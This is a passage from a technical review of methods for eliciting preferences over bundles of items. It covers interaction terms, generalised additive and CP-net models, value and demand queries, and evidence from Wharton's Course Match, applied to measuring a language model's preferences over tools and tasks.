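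Twenty items form 1,140 triples, but a random sample is enough to detect reasonably common interactions. If 5 per cent of the triples had an interaction, a sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. Such a sample could easily miss a single important triple.

A question about a larger bundle tests for more interactions at once. A bundle of ten items contains 120 triples and 210 sets of four, and an interaction in any of them affects the bundle's value. But positive and negative interactions may cancel out, and a wrong prediction doesn't show which items caused it. We would have to ask about smaller bundles drawn from the ten to find those items.

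### When the system only makes comparisons

Often we only know which of two bundles a system prefers. Each answer is then an inequality between sums of unknown terms. Write m(c) for the value of c alone and m(c,d) for the interaction between c and d. If the system prefers {c,d} to {a,b}, then

m(c) + m(d) + m(c,d) > m(a) + m(b) + m(a,b).

Suppose we also know that the system ranks the single items a, b, c, d from best to worst. Since a is worth more than c, and b more than d, the inequality can hold only if m(c,d) is larger than m(a,b). So at least one of the pairs must interact, but we can't tell whether c and d are complements, a and b are substitutes, or both.

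*Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) deals with this uncertainty by sometimes making no prediction. Its method predicts that a person prefers A to B only if A has the higher value under all the simplest valuations that fit the answers. Without this restriction to simple valuations, any set of items could have any interaction, and hardly any prediction would be certain.

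The method first looks for the smallest interactions that could explain the answers. It checks whether any additive valuation satisfies all the inequalities. If none does, it allows interactions between pairs, then triples, and so on. This step is fast even with very many possible terms, because the program only needs to count how many items the bundles in the answers share. Of the remaining valuations, the method then keeps those with the fewest nonzero terms, and breaks ties in favour of terms that involve fewer items. This second step is computationally hard in general, so the method uses an integer-programming solver.

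To decide whether A beats B, the program searches for one of these simplest valuations that ranks B at least as high as A. If there isn't one, it predicts A. If there is one, it repeats the search with A and B swapped. It predicts B if the second search finds nothing, and otherwise makes no prediction.

In the four-item example, suppose we know only that the system welcomes each item and ranks them a, b, c, d. An additive valuation explains these answers, so the method makes the same predictions as the matching test, including the wrong prediction that the system prefers {a,b} to {c,d}. If we then ask about those two bundles and learn that the system prefers {c,d}, no additive valuation fits. The two simplest explanations are now a positive interaction between c and d, or a negative interaction between a and b. Under both, {a,c} ranks above {b,d}, so the method still predicts that. Whether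 {c,d} ranks above {a,c} depends on which explanation is correct, so the method makes no prediction about that pair.

Suppose we ask about that comparison too, and the system chooses {c,d}. This leaves only the explanation with a positive interaction between c and d. The method then wrongly predicts that the system prefers {a,b} to {a,c}, when their actual values are 7 and 8. This happens because the method assumes that items don't interact until an answer requires an interaction, and no answer so far has required one between a and b. The simplest valuations can therefore all agree on a prediction that is wrong.

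### How well cautious predictions did

Gilbert and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who rated bundles of eight items. The users' valuations had about 12 nonzero terms on average, and usually no interactions between more than four items. Ratings of 12 to 29 bundles gave the method between 66 and about 400 comparisons to learn from. When it predicted which of two differently rated bundles a user preferred, its accuracy was almost always above 85 per cent, and it was more accurate than the alternatives. It made fewer predictions than the alternatives did, but the number rose as it had more comparisons to learn from.

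A second test used film ratings by 50 people, with each film described by eight features, mainly genres. The table compares the method with the two strongest of the three alternatives. One of these, a support vector machine, is a standard way of sorting examples into two classes.

| Method | Pairs with a prediction | Predictions that were correct | Differently rated pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
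| Robust ordinal regression | 60% | 76% | 83% |
| Linear regression | 100% | 55% | 90% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 55% | 92% |

Much of the difference between 76 and 55 per cent comes from ties. The researchers counted any prediction about two films with equal ratings as an error. Linear regression always made a prediction, and it ordered 90 per cent of the differently rated pairs correctly, so most of its errors must have been on ties. So on the films, the cautious method's main advantage was that it often made no prediction when the person had no preference. The simulations are better evidence that its predictions are more accurate when a preference exists, although the simulated valuations had the form the method assumes.

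The method works with a fixed set of answers and doesn't choose the next question. It also assumes every answer is correct, so a single mistake could make it add an interaction that doesn't exist. Gilbert and colleagues leave both problems for future work. With a language model, we would at least want to ask each question several times and use the majority answer.

### Generalised additive networks

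We need fewer questions if we already know which items interact. Suppose we know that the context window interacts only with the notes file, and the interpreter only with the dataset. We can then write

v(S) = u₁(a, b) + u₂(c, d),

where u₁ depends only on which of a and b the system has, and u₂ only on which of c and d it has. This is a *generalised additive* valuation. The values of groups add up, but items can interact in any way within a group. Groups may also overlap. Gonzales and Perny (2005), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, give the example of a meal in which the choice of starter depends on the main course, the choice of wine also depends on the main course, and the dessert is independent. The groups are then starter and main course, main course and wine, and dessert alone.

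Fishburn's lottery test extends to groups. A valuation is a sum of group values exactly when the system is indifferent between any two lotteries that give it the same chance of each combination within each group. For our two groups, we could offer a choice between an even chance of all four items or nothing and an even chance of {a,b} or {c,d}. Both lotteries are worth 8.5, so the system is indifferent, as it should be if the groups are right.

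The questions are also about lotteries. We ask what chance of getting both the interpreter and the dataset, {c,d}, and otherwise nothing, would be as good as getting the interpreter for certain. The answer is 30 per cent, because the interpreter is worth 3 and the pair is worth 10. For the dataset, the answer is 10 per cent. In the other group, the context window is as good as a five-in-seven chance of {a,b}, and the notes file is as good as a four-in-seven chance. To put both groups on the same scale, we ask what chance of {c,d} would be as good as {a,b} for certain, and the answer is 70 per cent. If we set {c,d} at 10, these five answers give us the values of all 15 bundles.

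Gonzales and Perny arrange the groups in a network, linking those that overlap. They start with a group at the edge, work out its values while holding the overlap fixed, and then move inwards. If the links form a loop, they merge some groups until the loop disappears, but the larger groups can add unnecessary questions.

Their questions always specify the whole outcome, including the parts that don't change. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) consider this unrealistic for people when an outcome has more than a few parts. They show that a question only has to mention the group itself and any neighbours, meaning things that share another group with one of its members. The neighbours stay at a fixed default level. Questions about full outcomes are needed only to put the groups on a common scale, with at most two per group. *Minimax regret based elicitation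 of generalized additive utilities* (2012) also uses comparisons between full outcomes for this purpose, because they are usually much easier to answer than questions about amounts.

Leaving out the neighbours would be a mistake, because they can change the answer. In an example by Gonzales and Perny, someone is indifferent between a middle option and a lottery over the best and worst ones at a probability of 0.505, 0.467 or 0.519, depending on a neighbour that the short question doesn't mention. Language models can read long descriptions easily, so it is probably better to describe the full outcome to them, which also stops them from filling in the background themselves.

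Braziunas and Boutilier tested their approach on a car-rental problem with 26 features and about 62 billion possible combinations. With 13 groups of at most five features, 378 numbers were enough to describe a customer's preferences. The program asked simulated customers yes-or-no questions, each time choosing the question with the highest expected improvement to its recommendation. After 50 questions, the value lost by recommending the wrong car fell by at least half. Randomly chosen questions reduced this loss by at most 20 per cent, even after 100 questions. The test favoured the method because the simulated customers made no mistakes and the program was given the groups and their common scale in advance.

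This form can express any valuation if one group contains every item, but it then saves nothing over valuing each bundle separately. If the groups are small, it can't express an interaction between items that never appear in the same group. Gonzales and Perny think it is unreasonable to ask people about groups of more than three, and Braziunas and Boutilier say finding the right groups is a priority for further research.

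The values of overlapping groups also have no meaning on their own. If the interpreter belonged to two groups, we could count its value of 3 in either one without changing the value of any bundle. We can therefore safely compare the totals, but not the values for one group.

### CP-nets

A *CP-net*, or conditional preference network, can be built without asking about amounts or lotteries. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) ask a person which other features affect their preference about a given feature, then which option they prefer for each combination of those other features, with everything else equal. In their example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine, but prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup.

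These answers settle the whole ranking. Fish soup with white wine comes first, then fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white. Fish soup with red comes second, even though red wine is the wrong choice with fish, because the diner cares more about the soup than about the match. One can also easily find the best meal in a larger network by choosing the soup first and then whichever wine goes with it.

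For bundles, the question would be whether the system prefers having an item to lacking it, given what else it has. This is useful for tasks, because a system might welcome a data-analysis task if it has an interpreter and prefer not to have the task otherwise, and a CP-net can record this. But in the four-item example, the system always prefers having an item, so the answers would show only that adding items makes a bundle better. The dataset adds 1 without the interpreter and 7 with it, but the system would answer "yes" in both cases.

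A CP-net cannot represent how one feature trades off against another. If someone prefers a₁ to a₂ and b₁ to b₂, and neither preference depends on the other feature, we know that a₁ with b₁ is best, but not whether a₁ with b₂ beats a₂ with b₁. According to *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, most complete rankings don't fit any CP-net without loops, while generalised additive valuations can represent complete rankings.

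CP-nets with loops, in which two preferences depend on each other, can be contradictory. Indifference can cause contradictions too. Suppose a system doesn't care whether it gets Python or R, but wants the manual to match the language. If it has a Python manual, it would rather have Python, so it isn't indifferent between the languages when all else, including the manual, is equal. Recording it as indifferent between them, with a preference about the manual that depends on the language, therefore creates a contradiction. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating two such features as one, so the system would choose between pairs of language and manual.

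### Conditional importance networks

Bouveret, Endriss and Lang, in *Conditional Importance Networks*, designed a language for exactly the trade-offs that CP-nets leave out. Each statement has the form "if I have these items and none of those, I would rather get this set than that set, all else equal". For the system in the example, two such statements are:

- If I have the interpreter, I would rather get the dataset than the notes file.
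- If I don't have the interpreter, I would rather get the notes file than the dataset.

Both are true whether or not the system has the context window. With the interpreter, the dataset adds 7 and the notes file adds at most 4. Without the interpreter, the dataset adds 1 and the notes file adds at least 2.

Bouveret and colleagues show that such statements can express every strict ranking of bundles in which adding an item always makes a bundle better. The conditions must be able to specify both which items the system has and which it lacks. The system prefers the notes file to the interpreter when it has nothing else, but prefers the interpreter when it has the context window. If we left out "and I don't have the context window" from the first statement, it would apply in both situations and contradict the second. We must also be able to compare sets of several items, or we couldn't record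 that someone prefers one item to all the others together.

The language can't express amounts. It also can't represent unwelcome items, which makes it a poor fit for many tasks. Showing that one bundle beats another can take a very long time, because it requires a chain of statements leading from the first to the second, and some chains are exponentially long. Checking whether a set of statements is consistent is just as hard in general. Both problems become easy if every statement compares two single items without conditions, but for bundles of equal size the method then reduces to the matching test.

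### A sequence of questions for a language model

We propose a practical procedure for language models that combines these methods. None of the works above has tested the combination.

We first ask about single items and "nothing", stating in each prompt that the system has no other items on the list. We then screen pairs of items for interactions. With twenty items, we can ask about all 190 pairs. With hundreds, we could start with pairs that the system reports it would use together or that seem to do the same job, much as building a CP-net starts with asking what each preference depends on. We should also test some random pairs, because the system may be unable to identify which of its preferences interact.

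The third step is to ask conditional questions about the pairs that seem to interact, such as "Given that you already have c, do you prefer d or b?" In the example, the system prefers b to d when it has nothing, but d to b when it has c. Since b alone is worth 3 more than d alone, this reversal means that the interaction between c and d must exceed the one between c and b by more than 3.

An interaction may exist even if the preference doesn't reverse. Given a, the system still prefers b to d, because a reduces the value of b by only 2. We should therefore compare b with an item closer in value. Given a, the system prefers c to b, although b alone is worth 1 more than c alone. If a doesn't interact with c or d, these two answers show that the interaction of a and b is between −3 and −1.

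When two items are strong complements, a single alternative may not be valuable enough to give an upper limit on what one adds to the other, so we can offer several items together. For example, when the system has the interpreter (c), it is indifferent between adding the dataset (d) and adding both a and b, because either choice leaves it with a bundle worth 10. The dataset therefore adds 7 when the system has the interpreter, the same as a and b together. Since the dataset is worth 1 alone, its interaction with the interpreter is 7 − 1 = 6. This calculation assumes that the interpreter doesn't interact with a or b, which the screen of pairs should already have shown.

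The last step is to test the estimates on larger bundles. The most useful comparisons are those where adding up single-item values predicts a different choice than the estimates with pair interactions do. Single-item values add up to 12 for {a,b,c} and 9 for {a,c,d}, but including the pair interactions changes the totals to 10 and 15, which reverses the order. A comparison between {a,c} and {b,d} would be much less informative because both methods predict the same choice.

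If the predictions fail, we can look for the items responsible, add a term for them or put them in the same group, and fit the values again. We then need new bundles for the next test, because the new values will already fit the answers we used to correct them.

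## How many questions does a full valuation take?

For twenty items, the single items and the pairs come to 210 questions, which is enough if no group larger than a pair interacts. How many more a researcher needs depends on the valuation and the aim. Learning the exact value of every bundle takes the most questions. Estimating every value roughly, or finding only the best bundle or the best way to divide the items among several agents, can take far fewer. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) describes dividing items as a learning problem with an unusual goal, because the questioner faces several unknown valuations but only has to find the best division.

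How fast the number of questions grows with the number of items, n, matters most. If it grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the growth is *polynomial*, and computer scientists usually consider the task manageable. If each additional item multiplies the number of questions by some constant, as with 2^n, the growth is *exponential*.

### Learning every value

In a *value query*, a researcher asks what one named bundle is worth. Each answer gives one equation for the interaction terms, and a valuation of n items has 2^n − 1 of these terms. If each term can be any number, the researcher needs as many equations as terms, so they have to ask about every bundle.

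Even if we assume free disposal, a full valuation can still take a very large number of questions. *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (Blumrosen and Nisan, 2005) gives an example in which every bundle is worth twice the number of items in it, except for one hidden bundle, which contains half of all the items and is worth 2 more than that. With twenty items, the hidden bundle is one of 184,756 bundles of ten, and it is worth 22 while the others are worth 20. An answer of 20 rules out only the bundle in the question, so an unlucky researcher would have to ask about nearly all of them.

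The number of questions falls sharply if only small groups of items interact. If no group of more than k items interacts, there is one unknown term for each bundle of up to k items, and for a fixed k the number of terms grows like n^k, where n is the number of items. Twenty items have 210 unknown terms if k is 2, 1,350 if k is 3, and 6,195 if k is 4, but 616,665 if k is 10. *Combinatorial Auctions with K-Wise Dependent Valuations* (Conitzer, Sandholm and Santi, 2005) shows that a polynomial number of value queries is enough for any fixed k. A polynomial number is no longer enough if k can grow with n, however slowly.

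Even when the values are known, finding the best way to divide the items among several bidders can be hard. Conitzer and colleagues also show that this problem is NP-hard even if items interact only in pairs, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### Two classes that need few questions

A valuation can take relatively few questions to learn even when large groups of items interact. *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, 2003) describes a class of valuations called Toolbox DNF, in which the items are tools for a list of tasks. Each task requires certain tools and has a positive value, and a bundle is worth the total value of the tasks it makes possible.

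The earlier example of write access, tests and release permission belongs to this class. Each item is worth 2 alone, any two are worth 4, and all three are worth 16. We can describe these values with four tasks. Three are worth 2 each and require one item each, a different one for each task. The fourth is worth 10 and requires all three items. A researcher who doesn't know the tasks can find them as follows.

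1. Start with all the items, and try leaving them out one at a time. If the rest still has a positive value, leave the item out for good. Otherwise, put it back. Leaving out write access leaves 4, and leaving out the tests as well leaves 2. Leaving out release permission too would leave 0, so it stays. The first task requires only release permission and is worth 2.
2. Subtract the value of this task from every bundle that contains its tools, and repeat the search with what remains. The next two searches find the tasks for the tests and for write access.
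3. The value of all three items, minus the three tasks, is now 16 − 6 = 10. Leaving out any item reduces the remainder to 0, so the last task requires all three and is worth 10. Nothing remains, and the search is over.

Each search takes at most one value query per item. Thirty tasks with twenty tools would therefore take about 600 queries, even if some tasks required ten tools. The method saves nothing for three items, because there are only seven bundles.

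The method is reliable only if no items are substitutes. Suppose that in the four-item example the context window and the notes file were worth 4 less together than separately, and the interpreter and the dataset were worth 4 more. All four items together would then be worth 13, the sum of their separate values. After finding the four single-item tasks, the search would find nothing left and stop, missing both interactions.

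Zinkevich and colleagues also study *read-once formulas*, which can represent some substitutes. These formulas combine items in a tree, where each item appears once. Each branching point takes the sum of its inputs, takes the largest input, or gives the sum only if every input is positive. A formula for a holiday might count a destination only if it has both a flight and a hotel, then take the best destination. The number of value queries needed to learn such a formula grows like n². If the formula uses only sums and maxima, queries about single items and pairs are enough to determine the whole tree, because each pair is worth either the sum of its items' values or the larger of the two.

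The original four-item valuation doesn't fit either class. The context window and the notes file are substitutes, which Toolbox DNF can't represent. Together they are worth 7, which is neither the sum of their separate values nor the larger of them.

### Asking with prices

A *demand query* gives a price for each item and asks which bundle the system would take. The system should choose the bundle whose value exceeds its total price by the most, or nothing if every bundle costs more than it is worth.

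Asking the system once which bundle it would buy at set prices is enough to find the hidden bundle among twenty items. If every item costs 2.1, an ordinary bundle costs more than it is worth, but the hidden bundle costs 21 and is worth 22, so the system chooses it.

In the four-item example, we can set each price 0.5 above the item's separate value, so the items cost 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and 1.5.

| Bundle | Value | Price | Difference |
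|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {a} | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| {a,b} | 7 | 10 | −3 |
| {c,d} | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| {a,c,d} | 15 | 10.5 | +4.5 |
| {b,c,d} | 14 | 9.5 | +4.5 |
| {a,b,c,d} | 17 | 15 | +2 |

The system takes the interpreter and the dataset. It would take nothing if no bundle were worth more than the sum of its items, so this one question tests for complements of every size. It would also detect the interaction between write access, tests and release permission, which questions about pairs miss. At 2.5 each, any two of these items cost more than they are worth together, but all three cost 7.5 and are worth 16.

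Demand queries can replace value queries too. To find how much the dataset adds to the interpreter, we make the interpreter free, set the other items' prices too high for the system to take them, and look for the price at which it stops taking the dataset, which is 7. Halving the range with each question, we can find any whole number between 0 and 1,023 in ten questions. A bundle's value is the sum of what its items add one after another, so a bundle of twenty items takes at most 200 demand queries. Blumrosen and Nisan prove that a polynomial number of demand queries can always replace a value query, but that replacing one demand query can take exponentially many value queries.

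Demand queries leave much more of the work to the respondent, however. To answer one about twenty items correctly, a system has to find the best of 1,048,576 options, one of which is to take nothing. A language model might easily overlook the hidden bundle and reply that it would take nothing. The model also needs a reason to save its money, because if the prompt gives it points that are useless afterwards, it should take everything it can afford.

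### A limit for every kind of question

Better questions can't always avoid exponential growth. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves that finding the best division of L items between two agents can require at least as much communication as one agent's complete valuation, which has 2^L − 1 numbers. The proof shows that any successful procedure must also discover a price for each bundle such that both agents are content with their shares. For every price list in which adding items to a bundle never lowers its price, there is a pair of valuations for which only that list works.

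The four-item example shows why so much information is necessary. Suppose we divide the items between our system and a second agent, which values its share at 17 minus our system's value for the rest. If our system gets {a,b}, which it values at 7, the second agent gets {c,d}, which it values at 10. The total is 17, as it is for each of the other 15 divisions.

To be certain that a division is the best, we have to know that no other division has a higher total. If we never learned the system's value for {a,c}, it might be 8.5 instead of 8, and giving the system those two items would raise the total to 17.5. So we need information about every bundle.

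We can use this to prove that different valuations need different conversations. Take two different valuations that both give 17 for the full set of four items, and pair each with a second agent that mirrors it in this way. Suppose both pairs produced exactly the same questions and answers. If we swapped the second agents, the conversation would stay the same, because each agent answers from its own valuation, so the procedure would recommend the same division for both new pairs. If that division totals more than 17 in one new pair, it totals less than 17 in the other, where giving everything to one agent would be better. If it totals exactly 17 in both, one of them has a better division, because the two valuations differ on some bundle. Either way, the procedure fails to find the best division for one of the new pairs, so the original conversations must differ. There are far too many valuations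 for all the conversations to be short.

Nisan and Segal assume throughout that the agents follow the procedure truthfully. The limit comes from the amount of information an agent must convey, so it would apply even to an AI system that knew all its values and never made a mistake. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't necessarily help. With two agents, giving everything to the one that values it more guarantees at least half of the best possible total, and any better guarantee requires exponential communication. For some probability distributions over valuations, that requirement holds on average, not just in the worst case.

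### Approximating values when returns diminish

Nisan and Segal show that dividing items optimally still requires exponential communication when valuations are submodular, meaning they have diminishing returns. Learning every value exactly also takes many questions. For example, suppose a bundle of fewer than ten items is worth the number of items in it, a bundle of more than ten is worth 10, and each bundle of ten is worth 10 or 9.5. The valuation is submodular for any combination of these values, so with twenty items there are 184,756 ten-item bundles whose values we must learn separately.

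Even with ideal demand queries, a full valuation would take at least 9,238 questions, because each answer picks out one of 1,048,576 options and so gives only as much information as 20 yes-or-no answers.

But if we estimated every bundle of ten at 9.75, we would be wrong by less than 3 per cent without asking about any of them. Other submodular valuations are harder to approximate, though the algorithm mentioned earlier, from *Sketching stochastic valuation functions*, comes within a factor of roughly √n of every value using a polynomial number of value queries.

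For 100 items, this factor is about 10. Suppose the estimates are never too high and never less than a tenth of the true value. A bundle with an estimate of 50 is then worth between 50 and 500, so it is better than one with an estimate of 4, which is worth at most 40. But it may not be better than one with an estimate of 20, which could be worth up to 200. We can therefore use such estimates to tell valuable bundles from nearly worthless ones, but often not to tell which of two good bundles is better.

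Without diminishing returns, a polynomial number of value queries can't guarantee even this. Blumrosen and Nisan use valuations in which every bundle with more than half the items is worth 1, and a smaller bundle is worth 1 if it contains a certain hidden set and 0 otherwise. A researcher who hasn't found the hidden set can't tell whether an untested small bundle is worth 1 or 0, and no estimate is within a finite factor of both.

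### Finding a good division

Finding a good division of the items takes much less information than estimating every value well. Blumrosen and Nisan list the best guarantees known in 2005 for procedures that use a polynomial number of demand queries. If all the agents have submodular valuations, such a procedure can reach about 63 per cent of the best total, however many items there are. If the valuations are only subadditive, which rules out complements, it can reach half. With no restriction beyond free disposal, the best total may exceed the one achieved by a factor that grows like √n, where n is the number of items. With value queries alone, that factor grows at least as fast as n/log n.

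Typical valuations may take fewer questions than the worst ones. Hudson and Sandholm tested this with simulated bidders, whose valuations they generated at random under free disposal. A program made value queries until it could prove that it had found the best division, and the researchers averaged the results over ten sets of valuations.

Choosing bundles purely at random saved almost no questions. The successful version also chose at random, but only among bundles that could still be part of the best division. For example, suppose the program has already found a division worth 100, and the second bidder values all the items together at 30. Any bundle that the first bidder values at less than 70 then can't be part of the best division, and by free disposal neither can any smaller bundle inside it. With two bidders and ten items, the program needed an average of 361 of the 2,046 possible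 questions, or about 18 per cent. This share fell as the number of items grew.

Hudson and Sandholm then had the program alternate between value queries and questions about which of two bundles a bidder prefers, which they weighted at a tenth of a value query. The average weighted total fell only from 361 to 324. Comparisons are more useful without free disposal, because the program can then infer nothing about one bundle from the value of another, and with value queries alone it would have to ask about every bundle. This case matters for AI systems that have to do unwelcome tasks, since adding such a task can lower a bundle's value.

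Weissteiner and colleagues needed only 100 questions per bidder because they didn't require proof that the resulting division of items was the best. Each bidder first reports the values of 40 bundles, mostly random ones, and the program trains a neural network on each bidder's answers. The networks are built so that adding an item never lowers a bundle's estimated value. Each network also produces an optimistic estimate, which is higher for bundles unlike those the bidder has already valued. The program finds the division with the highest total optimistic estimate, has the bidders value their shares in it, and retrains the networks with the new answers.

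The researchers ran it on 50 simulated auctions of each of three types, all modelled on radio spectrum sales. The table shows how far, on average, the final division's total fell below the best possible total.

| Type of auction | Optimistic estimates | Ordinary estimates | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSVM | 0.39% | 0.70% | 31.73% |
| SRVM | 0.06% | 0.23% | 28.56% |
| MRVM | 7.77% | 8.16% | 48.79% |

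Most of the gain came from using a trained network to choose the questions. Optimistic estimates beat ordinary ones by a statistically significant margin only in the SRVM auctions. Random questions were also at a disadvantage because the final division can use only bundles that bidders have valued, and randomly chosen bundles often overlap.

These results are encouraging for AI systems, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated bidders answered without error, and the researchers tuned the networks for each type of bidder on many other simulated auctions. Nobody has a comparable simulator of AI systems' preferences, and tuning on the wrong kind of valuation could cause the method to miss the interactions that matter.

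### What changes with a language model

A language model can answer far more than the 100 questions allowed to each bidder in these auctions, and researchers can ask each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. The table shows how many items a researcher could handle when using value queries to learn every value exactly.

| Questions | No interactions | Pairs only | Groups of up to three | Any interactions |
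|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 446 | 84 | 16 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 14,141 | 843 | 26 |

If items interact only in pairs, 100,000 questions are enough for most practical lists of tools or tasks. If any group of items can interact, that many questions cover only 16 items, and a thousand times as many would cover only 26.

A language model can also write a program that calculates its preferences, and a short program could give values for all the bundles of a hundred items. Zinkevich and colleagues remark that elicitation would be easy if we could ask for such a program, but that people can't describe their preferences this way.

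The program might not match the model's choices, so the researcher would have to compare the two on bundles that the model wasn't shown when it wrote the program. Most possible valuations are also too complicated for any short program to describe. Even when a short description exists, value queries may not find it quickly. The hidden bundle of ten, for example, takes only one line to describe, but a researcher might need nearly 184,756 queries to find it.

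## How well do single-item reports work in course allocation and auctions?

A student choosing five of 25 courses has 53,130 possible schedules, too many to value one by one, so some business schools ask students to score single courses and use a computer to add up the scores. Researchers have also asked students to choose between whole schedules, so we can check how often the summed scores predicted those choices.

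### The reporting language of Course Match

*Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that the Wharton business school has used since 2013. Students score each course from 0 to 100. They can also enter an adjustment between −200 and 200 for any pair of courses, which counts only if a schedule contains both. A schedule's value is the sum of its scores and adjustments.

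The system gives every student a nearly equal budget of artificial money and looks for prices at which demand for places roughly matches supply. It then uses the values each student reported to buy them the best schedule they can afford, in effect answering a demand query for the student.

If the four items in our example were courses, a student could report their preferences exactly by giving a, b, c and d scores of 50, 40, 30 and 10, with adjustments of −20 for taking a and b together and +60 for taking c and d together. A student who entered only the scores would again appear to like {c,d} least of the six pairs.

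The language can't express interactions that need three or more courses. Wharton's committee considered allowing adjustments for larger sets but thought students would find them too complicated. Even some simple preferences take a lot of work to enter. A student who wants at most one of five similar courses has to adjust all ten pairs.

Students at some other schools can report less about their preferences. According to *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022), they sort courses into four priority groups and rank the courses within each group. The only interaction they can report is that they don't want two particular courses together, so they can't report complements.

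### How often the scores predicted choices

*Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) tested the system on 132 Wharton MBA students before the school adopted it. The students saw 25 real courses for the coming term and had ten minutes to enter scores and adjustments. They also chose courses through Wharton's existing system, an auction with artificial money. Each student then compared up to 19 pairs of schedules, saying which they preferred and how strongly. Most pairs matched a schedule the student had received with another student's schedule, or with one the student would have received with a different budget.

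The reported values predicted 84 per cent of 1,661 choices. The figure rose to 92 per cent when students said they strongly preferred one schedule. Most errors were small. In half of them, the values put the rejected schedule ahead by 38 points or less, about a third of the score of one very popular course. Only 2.4 per cent of all comparisons had errors of more than 100 points.

Budish and Kessler treated the choices as the students' true preferences, reasoning that comparing two schedules is much easier than putting numbers on courses. But the choices were somewhat noisy too. When the researchers asked 115 students to compare the same two schedules twice, with left and right reversed, 17 changed their answer. Some of the 17 may have liked both schedules equally, since the form had no option for a tie. The students also knew that their answers wouldn't affect their real timetables, which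 may have made them less careful. The scores may therefore have been somewhat more accurate than 84 per cent suggests.

The errors still mattered. By their reported values, 79 students got a better schedule from the new system than from the auction, and 35 got a worse one. When the researchers asked them to choose between the two, only 56 consistently preferred the new system's schedule and 42 the auction's.

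We would expect the reported values to exaggerate the benefit in this way, because the new system picks the affordable schedule with the highest reported total and so tends to pick schedules whose totals are too high. The same would happen to a developer who estimated the value of many bundles and gave an AI system the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates were correct on average, the estimate for the chosen bundle would probably be too high.

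### Where the errors came from

Students found it much easier to rank courses than to say how much they wanted each one. Budish and Kessler separated the comparisons that a student's ranking could settle, as in the matching test, from those that depended on the scores. For example, a ranking doesn't show whether a student would prefer their first, second, eighth, ninth and tenth choices together to their third through seventh.

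Errors were 21 percentage points more common when the prediction depended on the scores. The two schedules' reported values also tended to be closer in these comparisons, which explains part of the difference. After the researchers adjusted for this, the gap was still 15 points.

It is harder to tell how much error came from interactions. Students could adjust 300 pairs of courses, but they adjusted 1.08 on average, and at least half adjusted none. Perhaps few courses interacted, or perhaps students didn't report the interactions they had in mind because each one required selecting two courses and typing a number, and they had only ten minutes. Students weren't asked directly about particular pairs, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. A missing adjustment is therefore weak evidence that two courses don't interact.

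The adjustments that students did enter seem to have been reasonably accurate. Only 87 comparisons involved an adjustment, and errors were slightly less common in these than in the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some students also cared about features of a schedule that they had no way to report. Wharton's committee suggested two such features: having at least one class every day from Monday to Thursday, and having no long gaps between classes. Both depend on the whole schedule, so adjustments for pairs can't capture them. When the schedule with the lower reported value had one of these features and the other schedule lacked it, errors were 6 percentage points more common, although this was only marginally significant. The effect was 15 points for having a class every day, but only 15 errors were of this kind.

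### Adding comparisons between schedules

Soumalias and colleagues tried to correct such mistakes by asking students to compare schedules before the system assigns places. Their program trains a neural network on a student's scores and adjustments. It then finds the affordable schedule that the network rates highest, asks the student to compare it with others, and retrains the network on the answers. It gives the comparisons more weight than the scores because people tend to make fewer mistakes when comparing schedules.

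In one of their examples, a student values four courses at 85, 70, 50 and 40 but reports 75, 77, 42 and 45. The student can afford any two courses except the first and second together. The second and fourth courses have the highest reported total of any affordable pair, but their true total is 110. The program asks whether the student would prefer the first and fourth, and the student says yes. After one more question, and without the student correcting any scores, the program finds the best affordable pair, the first and third, worth 135.

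The program keeps a ranked list of the schedules a student has compared. To place a new schedule, it starts in the middle of the list, and each answer rules out half of the remaining positions. With 25 answers, it can rank at least ten schedules, which settles all 45 comparisons between them.

The researchers tested the program on simulated students whose reports resembled those in the Wharton experiment. The table shows the value of the schedules that 100 students received, averaged over 500 simulations. The figures are percentages of the average value students would get if the system knew their full preferences.

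| Method | Average student | Worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Course Match | 79.3% | 41.5% |
| With 1 comparison | 80.1% | 42.6% |
| With 10 comparisons | 87.6% | 52.2% |
| With 20 comparisons | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| With 20 random comparisons | 80.9% | 44.1% |
| Course Match without reporting mistakes | 98.8% | 72.7% |

Ten comparisons recovered just over two-fifths of the average value lost to reporting mistakes. Random comparisons helped very little, because after about five the network could already predict more than 90 per cent of the answers. It predicted only 50 to 60 per cent of the answers to questions the program chose, so it learned much more from those answers.

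Most of the benefit of the comparisons came from correcting the scores rather than from revealing interactions. Ten comparisons raised the average value by 10.5 per cent when courses interacted, and by 9.0 per cent in a separate simulation where they didn't. Asking about bundles is therefore worthwhile even if we are fairly sure that the items' values add up, because the answers also correct mistakes about single items.

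The simulation doesn't measure how many interactions real students leave out. The researchers assumed that students forget roughly half of their adjustments. They chose that rate so that simulated students would report about one adjustment each, as the real students had. The simulated students also answered every comparison correctly in the main test. The gain could be smaller with real students.

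### Language models that answer for a person

Two systems from 2025 use a language model as a proxy that answers questions on a person's behalf. The model's answers are estimates of what the person wants, so they are not evidence about its own preferences.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a student writes a single description of their preferences, for example that two courses go well together or that they want a day off. A language model uses the description to answer about 300 comparisons between schedules, and the program uses those answers to correct the student's scores.

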